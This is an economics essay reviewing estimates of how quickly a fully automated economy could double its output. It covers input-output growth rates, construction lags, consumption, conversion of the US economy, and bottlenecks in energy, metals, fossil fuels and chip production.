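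Even after these corrections, a robot's payback time is not a doubling time for the economy. The $240,000 is the current price of the work, which is high because workers are scarce. Hundreds of millions of robots would push it down. A robot's earnings also cannot buy another robot unless someone has made the steel, the motors and the machine tools. In the maximum-growth composition, those industries are many times larger than the robot industry.

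In Binder's results, the economy's doubling time depends only weakly on how long a robot takes to earn back its price. With factories staffed around the clock and no construction lags, an economy whose robots earn back their price in six weeks doubles in about 11 months. If robots and computing were free, it would still take 10 months. If both cost ten times as much, a robot would need more than a year to earn back its price, and the economy would double in 18 months. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth. That seems too strong, since the doubling time rises by 70 per cent, although this is much less than the tenfold rise in the payback time.

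### Rates from the input-output tables

The input-output calculation covers the whole loop, including mines, power stations and builders. Its result depends heavily on utilization, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses four levels of it. The first is plants' current utilization. At full production, plants use all their capacity during existing shifts. At emergency utilization, they make as much as they could with staff at all hours, as in a war, allowing for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. At the last level, they run 168 hours a week with no downtime.

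| Growth rate per year | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags as well | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time, all costs included | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

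Binder expects an automated economy to run between the last two levels. Robots could service machines faster than human crews do, but cutting tools would still wear out and hot equipment would still have to cool. This gives a growth rate between 0.59 and 0.95 per year, or a doubling time of 9 to 14 months.

Longer hours have a larger effect than any single cost in the table. Going from current use to 168 hours a week more than doubles the growth rate. The emergency figures for factories come from a survey of what plants could produce, which is weaker evidence than records of actual output. If wear rose in proportion to output instead of depending only on age, the free-labour rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency utilization and by 0.09 at 168 hours a week. Wear probably depends on both, since presses wear out with use and weather damages warehouses even when they are idle.

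American industry is not unusual in this respect. Binder's comparison covers 18 OECD countries, though the data for Ireland and the United Kingdom look unreliable. In the other 16, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with Japan at 0.50 and the United States at 0.54. The average is also 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years. These rates assume free labour, current hours and no construction lags, so the comparable American figure is 0.61, not 0.59. The comparison is a good check on whether the result depends on something peculiar to the American economy or its statistics, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the method, which is the same for every country.

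### Construction lags

The growth equation assumes that a new factory starts work as soon as someone has made its parts. To see how much a construction lag matters, take an economy with one good, in which each unit of capital yields a units of new capital per year and wear is negligible. If new capital needs L years before it can start work, the capital that enters service today comes from the output of L years ago:

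dK/dt = a K(t − L)

Suppose capital grows at a constant rate, so that K is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this gives

g e^(gt) = a e^(g(t − L))

and dividing both sides by e^(gt) leaves

g = a e^(−gL)

The factor e^(−gL) is the economy's size L years ago divided by its size today. The faster the economy grows, the smaller it was, relative to today, when it made the machines now starting work, which limits how fast it can grow. Because g appears on both sides, the equation must be solved numerically. With a = 1, a half-year lag gives g = 0.70, since e^(−0.35) is 0.70, and a two-year lag gives g = 0.43.

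| Lag | Growth rate with a = 1 | With a = 2 | With a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Half a year | 0.70 | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| Two years | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

Without a lag, machines that are ten times as productive make growth ten times as fast. With a two-year lag, they make it only 2.6 times as fast. Taking logarithms of the formula shows why:

g = (ln a − ln g) / L

Productivity enters only through its logarithm, while the lag divides the whole expression. When a is 10 and the lag is two years, doubling productivity raises growth from 1.10 to 1.35, but halving the lag raises it to 1.75. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that growth stays close to the rate without a lag when the lag is short compared with the doubling time, but that a lag at least as long as the doubling time largely determines growth, and better machines then add little.

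In the full calculation, Binder multiplies the capital requirement for each good by e^(gL), where g is the annual growth rate and L is the lag in years, because resources tied up during the lag could have been growing. Binder uses one lag for structures, which make up about half of all capital, and another for everything else. At a growth rate of 0.59, a six-month lag raises the capital requirement for structures by 34 per cent. The program starts with a trial growth rate, raises the capital requirements to match, recalculates the rate and repeats until the rate stops changing.

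The headline rates assume a lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. A six-month lag implies a construction time of about a year, because builders commit materials gradually and the materials wait, on average, half the construction time. Most factories now take one to two years to build, so the assumed lag is short by present standards, but it does not require record speeds. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks that robot crews working around the clock could make three to six months normal.

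The one-good formula gives nearly the same growth rates as the full model. At emergency utilization, the growth rate before lags is 0.70, and the two lags average 3.5 months, or 0.29 years. Setting a = 0.70 and L = 0.29 gives 0.59, the same as the full model. At 168 hours a week, the formula gives 0.92 and the full model gives 0.95.

Growth would still be fast by ordinary standards if delays were longer. With delays of two years for every structure and six months for all equipment, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.46 per year at emergency utilization and double in a year and a half. These figures leave out the extra costs of mining and energy.

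A later part of the series gives each industry its own lags, including the time to get a new chip plant working properly and the time materials spend in transit. It assumes that permits take no time and that robots build as fast as the fastest projects on record, but it still allows time for concrete to harden. The result is 0.68, close to the 0.66 found when structures take six months and equipment five weeks. Both calculations leave out waiting lists. A buyer may wait years for a large transformer behind other orders, but an economy with the right proportions would have enough transformer factories to avoid such a queue.

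### What people consume

The rates so far assume that people consume nothing. To include consumption, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner maximizes the total benefit from consumption over time. The best growth rate is

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the return on investment, in this case the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the yearly discount rate, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η = 1.5, someone who consumes twice as much as another person gets 35 per cent as much benefit from an extra dollar.

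With η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.10, the formula reproduces Binder's savings-adjusted rates to within rounding. At emergency utilization, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, which gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, and people consume a little under half of the surplus (what is left after materials and replacements). At 168 hours a week, growth falls from 0.95 to 0.57 a year, the doubling time is 1.2 years, and people consume 40 per cent of the surplus.

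Both parameters are uncertain. Binder cites estimates of η from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. Starting from 0.59 and keeping ρ at 10 per cent, the doubling time is 1.4 years with η = 1 and 2.8 years with η = 2. That discount rate is high for a calm period, but a planner who feared a war or other catastrophe would have less reason to save for later. With ρ at 1 per cent and η at 1.5, the economy would double in 1.8 years.

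In a simpler calculation, Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services people receive. This implies a rate of about 0.83 with full reinvestment, between the emergency and 168-hour figures. With the emergency rate of 0.59, the one-good formula gives a doubling time of about 26 months. If people consumed four fifths of the surplus, it would be about five years.

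Real economies have no single planner, and Binder expects competition to push reinvestment up. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 per year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. Forethought lists this instability of slow growth among the main topics of its interview with Binder. Binder's argument is persuasive for rival states and firms that fear falling behind. It is weaker where voters can tax the owners of the machines and spend the money, or where the leading country has no close rival.

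### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, capital over value added | US manufacturing, free labour, present hours | 2.1 years, or 1.8 with compounding and wear |
| The same, adjusted | Running day and night, better management by AI | About 1 year or less |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot payback | $100,000 robot that earns $240,000 a year | 5 months before adjustments, 1 year or less after |
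| Binder, robot payback | $30,000 robot that earns $260,000 a year | 6 weeks, but not a doubling time for the economy |
| Binder, 16 OECD countries | Free labour, current hours, no lags | 1.0 to 1.8 years |
| Binder, US, emergency utilization | All costs and lags, full reinvestment | 1.2 years |
| Binder, US, 168 hours a week | All costs and lags, full reinvestment | 9 months |
| Binder, US, with consumption | η = 1.5, ρ = 0.10 | 2.2 years (emergency) or 1.2 years (168 hours) |

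These estimates are less independent than they look. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the capital-over-value-added method. Binder's series grew out of a project on which Arnscheidt had done much of the earlier work. Binder thanks Davidson for comments and cites the Davidson and Hadshar estimate as agreeing with the one in the series. Both estimates use American capital figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The robot payback method uses different data, but its authors adjusted the result by judgement until it was about a year.

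A rough but more independent estimate comes from engineering. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the designer of the "autofac" machine shop puts the capital doubling time of an ordinary shop with human staff at about a year. This excludes the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply the shop.

The estimates based on official capital data could therefore share an error. Binder's calculation values existing plant at its depreciated price. If a ten-year-old lathe cuts as fast as a new one but counts for half as much in the statistics, new capacity costs more than the data suggest, and growth would be slower than estimated. Part of the error would cancel out, because such a lathe also wears out more slowly than the statistics assume. Comparison with the OECD figures would not reveal the error if other countries value old machines in the same way.

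## Converting today's economy to maximum growth

If full automation arrived tomorrow, the American economy would take several years to double at first, though it could later double about once a year. To reach the maximum-growth composition, more than half of its output would have to move into construction, machinery, metals and a few related industries, compared with only about 1 per cent in Kuboniwa's Soviet calculation.

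Hospitals and restaurants cannot make turbines, so the few factories that make machine tools and steel have to build more factories like themselves before anyone can build power stations in large numbers. Binder modelled this conversion with the 2017 input-output tables and expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in another two.

### Growing from a seed

Binder's simplest version has only two parts. Investors set up an autonomous sector, staffed by robots, which reinvests all its output and grows at the von Neumann rate g. The rest of the economy stays the same size and gives the new sector a fixed share f of its yearly output, Y. If M is the new sector's capital, then

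dM/dt = gM + fY

Starting from nothing, the sector has this much capital after t years:

M = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, that happens when M = vY, or after

T = ln(1 + gv/f) / g

The share f appears only inside the logarithm, so it has little effect. Halving f makes the new sector half as large at every date, so the sector needs at most one extra doubling to catch up.

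Binder finds that output doubles in about five years if the new sector receives 13 per cent of GDP, and in about twelve if it receives 0.1 per cent. Round values of v = 3 and a growth rate of g = 0.6 give similar answers, 4.5 and 12.5 years. With these values, making the initial share 130 times smaller delays the doubling by eight years. The growth rate matters much more, since halving it to 0.3 raises the two times to 7 and 23 years.

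The 13 per cent is roughly what Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing. Binder treats it as an upper limit, because most other output is consumer goods and services that the new sector couldn't use. Even 13 per cent is generous, because it would leave nothing to replace worn-out houses and trucks, so the old economy would shrink. However, a sector that grows at 0.6 per year needs at most $1.67 of capital per dollar of net output, and with v = 1.67 the first time falls from 4.5 years to 3.6.

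A larger problem is that the formula has only one good, so whatever the old economy supplies counts as exactly what the new sector needs.

### Seventy-one industries

The full model drops the separate sector and follows 71 industries, because the 398-industry tables would take too long to solve. Each industry has a stock of plant that limits what it can produce. At every moment a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much to add. With x for the industries' outputs, z for their capacities and c for consumption and net exports, the limits are

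x ≤ z

Ax + Dz + K(dz/dt) + c ≤ x

where A, D and K are the matrices for materials, depreciation and capital. The second line means that materials, replacements, new plant and consumption together cannot use more of any good than industry produces. The planner can leave a factory idle, which saves its materials, but the factory still ages. In the basic version the planner cannot turn surplus plant into something else either, and can only let it wear out.

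Binder holds consumption of each good at today's level, so nobody becomes poorer or richer. Net exports also stay fixed. The planner tries to end with the largest possible economy in the maximum-growth composition, although the turnpike theorem implies that most other distant goals would lead to nearly the same path.

Industries grow at different speeds, so how fast the economy appears to grow depends on which one we measure. Machinery and primary metals double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Construction takes longer, and utilities (mainly electricity) take longest because they are already a large industry and need a great deal of capital. Binder measures the economy's size by its utilities, since every other industry needs energy.

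| Scenario | Utilities reach 2 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilization | 4.1 years | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With robot and computing costs, current utilization | 4.3 years | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| With robot and computing costs, emergency utilization | 2.4 years | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At emergency utilization, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. The maximum growth rate in this version of the model is 0.71 per year, which gives a doubling time of just under a year. The economy has therefore almost finished converting by the third doubling. At current utilization, the three doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years.

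Binder describes the emergency scenario as running all capital around the clock, but the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* separates emergency use from a 168-hour week. The transition model's rate of 0.71 is much closer to that part's emergency rate than to its 168-hour rate, so the results evidently allow for downtime.

Part of the gain from emergency utilization probably comes from existing power stations. In the Federal Reserve data behind *The AI Industrial Explosion*, utilities run at 73 per cent of capacity, so full use would raise their output by more than a third. Much of that spare capacity exists to meet peak demand, so factories could use it only by running at night and in mild weather, which robots could do.

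### Waiting for new plant

All these times assume that new plant starts work at once. With a half-year delay for all new plant, the first doubling at emergency utilization takes 4.1 years instead of 2.4, and with a one-year delay it takes 5.6. The first doubling is postponed by more than three times the length of the delay because the planner has to build machine-tool plants before turbine factories, and turbine factories before power stations, with a wait at each step. The model also starts with no projects under way, so no new plant enters service until the first delay is over.

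Half a year is short for the power industry. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, new generating capacity typically takes several years to build, high-voltage lines take seven to ten years or more, and buyers of large transformers wait two to four years. Some of this time comes from permits, lawsuits and order queues, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* excludes from its lags. But during the conversion the economy still has the wrong proportions, so buyers face long queues.

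The model's capacity limits represent shortages only at the level of whole industries. It groups transformers with household appliances, and machine tools with tractors and air conditioners. The planner can therefore make transformers in a washing-machine factory without changing any equipment. More detailed tables would probably show shortages within industries and slower initial growth.

### Saving and scrapping

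Holding consumption constant as the economy grows soon means investing nearly all of its output. In the emergency scenario without lags, investment passes 60 per cent of GDP by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. If constant consumption falls from four fifths of output to a tenth over four years, total output at today's prices has grown about eightfold, though utilities have only quadrupled. Utilities are therefore a cautious measure of the economy's size, and counting machines or dollars would show the first doubling sooner.

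Binder doubts that any standard theory can predict how much people would save in such a boom, and tries two simple rules. In the first, consumption grows at a steady rate after a one-year pause. The pause is necessary because several industries now sell their whole surplus to consumers and have nothing left for expansion. Even with fairly fast growth in consumption, utilities double in 3.2 years instead of 2.4. The second rule caps investment at a fixed share of GDP while protecting today's consumption:

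| Largest share of GDP invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.4 years (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 years (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (more than 10) |

The first figure is the time until utilities double, and the figure in brackets is the time until they quadruple, both at emergency utilization. Saving more than about 70 per cent brings no further gain, because the machinery and metals industries cannot expand any faster. A low savings rate slows the first doubling less than later ones, when those industries could grow quickly if they had the funds.

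The country also has about $50 trillion of existing buildings and equipment, most of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder let the planner demolish some of this and recover part of its value as building work, machinery or electronics for use elsewhere. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, this saved only a few months. Most of the capital is in use, and idle buildings such as empty houses are of little help where foundries are needed.

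Letting people put off buying durable goods also made a negligible difference. But Binder puts durables at under 2 per cent of consumption, which seems low for a country that buys so many cars. In the Second World War, American car makers also converted whole plants to making weapons. Deferring these purchases might therefore help more than it does in the model.

### The robots

The supply of robots does not limit the conversion. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth year at emergency utilization, and eventually doubles about once a year. On Binder's assumptions, 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million full-time employees. At $30,000 each, these 20 million would cost $600 billion, less than 2 per cent of the capital that American industry uses.

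Binder finds the early numbers broadly comparable with a forecast based on the supply of components. Denain and Rivière (2026) also take this approach in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* However, the model assumes that cheap robots able to do every job are available from the first day. Binder accepts that at first investors may hesitate, the first robot factories may still be starting up, and robot building crews may still be learning the work.

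In Binder's account, more people might crowd into factories during the boom. That would help with staffing, but not with the shortage of machine tools.

### Without a planner

The planner also knows the future, so it builds machine-tool factories in the first year to prepare for building power stations in the fourth. Firms in a market would have to rely on prices instead. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, which would at first make physical goods more expensive and bring idle factories back into use. A toolmaker could infer from high prices that tools are scarce now, but not whether the boom will outlast the ten or twenty years that a new plant is meant to run. A cautious firm would therefore build less than the planner does. Tsukui's study of Japan is somewhat reassuring, but Japan did not have to shift half of its output.

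The conversion also has to be financed. In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation keeps financing itself only if each advance generates enough new saving by the owners of capital and artificial labour to cover the extra investment it requires. A strong shift of income towards those owners can be enough, even if the advance lowers total output. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that such profitable investment might also raise interest rates, which would hurt people who had lost well-paid jobs and could not refinance their debts. Binder's planner avoids these problems because it can allocate the whole surplus directly.

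Regulation and slow adoption would add further delay. Binder considers a few years of diffusion negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work. That is fair when estimating when an automated economy will be large, but a few years could double the time it takes output to double once the technology exists. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

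### What could make it faster

Several other assumptions make the conversion look slower than it might be. One is that production methods never change, even where cheap robot labour could replace scarce machinery. Another is that the conversion starts from the economy of 2017. Binder expects that by the time full automation is possible, investment in automation will already have enlarged the industries that make capital goods, leaving less to convert.

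The assumption of fixed net exports may matter more. The planner cannot run a trade deficit to import machine tools from Germany or Japan, so all growth has to come from American plants. A single country could convert faster by importing what it lacks, at least until other countries wanted the same machines. A country with more heavy industry would also have less to convert. China makes about half the world's steel, but Binder found no reliable tables for it. Binder told a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that China's maximum growth rate is probably somewhat higher than America's, because Chinese producers use more labour and less capital.

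## Energy, minerals and chips as bottlenecks

Growth is slow during the conversion because today's economy has too few machine-tool factories and power stations. Even in an economy with the right proportions, some industries would reproduce themselves more slowly than the rest, and production would use up ores and fuels that no industry can make.

### The slowest essential industry

An industry's payback time is how long it takes to make enough of its own product to build a second copy of itself, including the product its suppliers use. A closed loop cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the longest payback time among the industries it needs.

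In the earlier economy of steelmakers and machinery makers, each extra dollar of yearly steel output requires $2 of machines, and building and maintaining those machines takes $1.50 of steel across the whole supply chain. The added capacity needs 1.5 years to produce that much steel, so its payback time is 1.5 years. If the economy grows at rate g, steelmakers have to devote a share of their output equal to 1.5g to their own expansion. That share cannot exceed 1, so g cannot exceed 1/1.5, or about 0.67 per year.

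Machinery has a payback time of one year, which would allow growth of 1.00 per year. The economy grows at only 0.40 per year because 40 per cent of the steel has to go into expanding the machinery industry. Payback times therefore set only an upper limit on growth.

### Energy payback

The energy payback time of a power system is the energy needed to build it divided by the energy it delivers per year. A solar panel that takes 500 kilowatt-hours to make and delivers 500 a year has a payback time of one year. An economy that ran only on such panels could not grow faster than 1.00 per year, even if nothing else needed energy. Published payback times are often shorter because they count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity.

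Binder calculated payback times from the 2017 tables, first for the present energy industry and then for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's large solar farms:

| | Payback time now | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Electricity | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
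| Computing | 0.03 years | 0.03 years |
| **Growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

These growth rates assume emergency utilization and no construction lags. The rate of 1.15 is higher than the 0.79 in the earlier calculation because Binder now excludes offices, vehicle cabs and other capital that exists only for human staff.

With present fuels, energy production is the tightest single constraint because oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, about six weeks. This constraint alone would still allow a growth rate of 9 per year. Free energy would raise the economy's growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because the economy would still have to build machine tools, steelworks and the rest of its plant. With solar power, electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 per year. The economy as a whole grows at 0.48 per year, and its doubling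 time rises from 7 months to 17.

The rise in electricity's payback time from one month to 19 exaggerates the disadvantage of solar panels, because payback time counts only an industry's own product. Much of the energy used to make a present-day power station's steel and cement came from burning coal and gas, so it is not counted. In an all-electric economy, that energy is electricity and is counted. Engineering estimates, which add up the energy used to make each component, give a payback time of around a year for present methods of generation.

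*The AI Industrial Explosion* also tests electrification with offices and cabs left in. One unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because motors waste less energy than engines, so total demand for electricity rises by 42 per cent. Growth falls from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the costs expected in 2030, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. With solar panels and no batteries, growth is 0.68, but factories would have to stop at night. One reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

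The headline growth rates in the series therefore look optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The series allows for costlier fuel and ore by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers growth only to 0.70 per year. Starting from a growth rate of 0.45 and adding the same construction lags gives about 0.40, or a doubling time of 1.7 years. This agrees with Binder's later statement that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. A power system redesigned for fast reproduction could generate the energy used to build it much sooner.

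### Copper, aluminium and iron

Metal production has two stages. Miners dig up ore, crush it and separate out a concentrate, which for copper is about 30 per cent metal. Smelters then turn the concentrate into pure metal. Poorer ore makes little difference to smelters, which receive the same concentrate, but halving the ore's grade (the share of metal in it) doubles the rock that miners have to dig and crush.

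*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that the mining capital needed per tonne of metal doubles when the ore grade halves. Evidence on energy use suggests that the relationship differs slightly by stage. Across 34 metals, halving the grade raised energy use in the whole supply chain by only about 50%, because smelting used the same amount of energy. Energy use in mining and crushing alone more than doubled, since poorer ores often need finer grinding.

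Copper is the bulk metal for which this matters most. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of it, and nearly all of that is still in use in wires, motors and buildings. Doubling the world's capital with the same methods would therefore take about another 800 million tonnes, from poorer deposits:

| World capital stock | Grade of the last ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne |
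|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful because ten times today's capital would contain 8 billion tonnes of copper, while geologists put total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at only 5 to 6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1 per cent, most copper is scattered as atoms inside the crystals of ordinary rock, rather than in separate mineral grains that a mill can isolate. Extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

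Long before that, manufacturers could switch to aluminium, which makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. But smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing copper with aluminium would ease an economy's ore shortage but increase its need for power.

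Iron is not scarce in this sense. Its ores contain 30 to 65 per cent metal, so the poorest needs only about twice as much digging per tonne of iron as the richest. At ten times today's rate of extraction, iron mining would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as it does today. Iron affects the growth rate more than copper does because steel makes up most of the metal in machines and buildings.

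Production of some minor metals is harder to expand. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, occurs together with other rare earths. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted elements. Ferrite magnets need no dysprosium but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Nickel deposits on land are poor, but the seabed in one part of the Pacific holds twice as much nickel as all reserves on land. No one has mined it commercially, partly because international rules are unfinished.

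Making metals harder to mine slows growth only slightly, because mining uses a small share of the loop's resources. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. But this test leaves the mines' energy use unchanged. In an economy short of electricity, crushing three times as much rock would slow growth more than the test suggests.

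### How long it takes to open a mine

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay objected that mines expand far too slowly for the economy to double every year. Developers now spend more than ten years on exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years on planning and permits, and 2.6 years on construction and starting production. The reply was that a three-year wait does not limit an economy to one doubling every three years. If the number of robots doubles every year, they can build mines for an economy eight times as large in each three-year cycle.

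The reply is right about construction. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a 2.6-year wait before resources start work multiplies the effective capital requirement by 4.6. A fivefold rise in the capital needs of all mines except oil and gas wells would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.70. But planners would have to know three years in advance where the next mines should go, and exploration would have to find deposits faster than growth uses them up. In a sudden boom, no amount of spending could open an unplanned mine on time.

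### Oil, gas and coal

Copper stays in use after it is mined, but most oil is used up. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that roughly a third of that, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain.

Building another copy of the world's capital would take 500 billion barrels of oil, and trucks, chemical plants and furnaces would use another 200 to 500 billion during the expansion. At that rate, the remaining oil would run out when the capital stock was 2.5 to 3 times its present size, after fewer than two doublings. Without the additional use, it would last until the stock was four times its present size. The cost of producing oil would rise before it ran out, as producers moved from Middle Eastern wells that break even at $27 a barrel to oil sands at $65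 and the Arctic at $90.

The 500 billion figure is a rough estimate based on the share of world output that goes into investment, adjusted for the above-average energy use of construction and heavy industry. A reader pointed out that smelters and power stations depend less on oil than on other fuels, and that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. Oil may therefore last longer than the estimate implies, and a shortage would not necessarily stop growth.

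Natural gas would last longer than oil, because people have used only 16 per cent of the recoverable total, compared with about half for oil. Geology would begin to limit gas use when the capital stock reached eight to ten times its present size. Coal is even more plentiful, with recoverable resources of more than 10,000 billion tonnes, and building today's capital took only about 130 billion. In an economy ten times as large, mines would be deeper and would need about four times as much capital per tonne. The main limit on coal is the climate, since burning it on this scale would be catastrophic, and gas has the same drawback to a lesser degree. How soon an automated economy stops burning fossil fuels therefore depends more on political decisions than on how much fuel remains.

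### Can chip production keep up?

Advanced chips are the most contested bottleneck. In the comments on the first part of the series, one reader suspected that the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year would be doubling the output of cutting-edge chips. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times. The reader doubted that money alone could expand such a complex industry so fast, and thought chips might become the limit around the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder conceded that the tables could fail to show a shortage within a larger industry. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion.

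An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States makes a stronger case for slow growth in *Why AGI May not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. An advanced factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Raising its yield, the share of chips that work, has historically taken another one to two years. Engineers have to run real silicon wafers through thousands of steps, look for faults and adjust the process, and a single run can take months. AI could analyse the faults faster, but it would still have to wait for each run to finish.

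The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity over the next two to three years from 14 per cent a year to 17 or 18. The post calls this estimate a guess. Robots add little to it because chip factories are already automated except for maintenance and repairs. That is a good reason to expect little extra output from existing factories, but robots could also build new factories and make the machines that go into them, so the argument is weaker for new factories.

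Those machines include ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 standard EUV systems in 2026. It planned to add 30 per cent for 2027 and was studying another 30 per cent for 2028, and the two increases would bring capacity to about 110. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October even this looked too low to meet customers' orders, and ASML was looking for ways to expand further.

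An economy growing by 30 per cent a year doubles every 2.6 years. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59, it expands by 80 per cent a year. The engineer says it would count against the pessimistic view if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would be a growth rate of 0.56 per year, almost exactly what a closed loop would need, but ASML's plans for 2028 fall well short of it.

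These plans are evidence against both sides. ASML already intends to expand faster without full automation than the engineer expects advanced chip capacity to grow with it. If ASML's output keeps growing by 30 per cent a year, the number of EUV machines in use will eventually grow at that rate too, and upgrades to existing machines will add further capacity. But money has not been enough to double the output of these machines every year. ASML has plenty of it and strong demand, with some customers asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, yet it still plans to grow at less than half the speed of Binder's economy.

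Delivery times alone are weaker evidence because they include time in a queue. *Why AGI May not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts the wait for an EUV machine at 12 to 18 months, although assembly takes only four or five. At the end of 2025, ASML's unfilled orders were worth about 14 months of sales. Large transformers also have long waits partly because of a queue. If a transformer factory with three years of orders tripled its capacity, a new customer would wait one year, even though each transformer took as long to build as before. In a boom, however, orders would also multiply, so the queue would shorten only if capacity grew faster than demand.

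Once the chip industry is the right size, its construction lag should slow growth less. Three years of construction means an average lag of 1.5 years. Another year to raise the yield brings the total to 2.5 years, which multiplies the capital behind each chip by 4.4 at a growth rate of 0.59. Binder finds that the economy can still double in 18 months if robot and computing costs rise tenfold, which is a larger increase than this. Binder's argument therefore holds on this point, at least for the chips in robots and data centres.

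Chipmaking could still limit growth, even as a small share of capital, if ASML cannot expand fast enough. If each robot needed a fixed number of advanced chips and EUV output could grow by only 30 per cent a year, the number of robots would eventually grow at that rate too, unless manufacturers used older chips or the AI directing the robots needed less computing. Makers of other specialised robot parts, such as gear reducers, would face the same problem.

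The total amount of computing looks like less of a constraint than how fast it can grow. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, finds that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that chip manufacturing alone will bring cumulative computing above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. If the estimate of brain-equivalent computing that Binder uses is right, a year's work by everyone now employed would take about 3 × 10³¹ operations. The ceiling is not a forecast of what factories will produce, but it is more than 30,000 times higher, which leaves room for considerable error in the brain estimate. Full automation would also relieve the shortage of skilled people if AI could acquire their know-how.

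The chip sceptics' argument is therefore more convincing than Binder's for the first few years, when ASML and its suppliers would have to expand more than twice as fast as ASML now plans. It is less convincing later, when the industry has had time to grow and robots can build its factories.

### Limits on speed and limits on size

Payback times and construction lags slow an automated economy's growth at any size. Ore, land and the climate hardly constrain a small automated economy, but they eventually stop a large one from growing. An automated sector that starts at 1 per cent of world industry can double six or seven times before it is as large as world industry is now.

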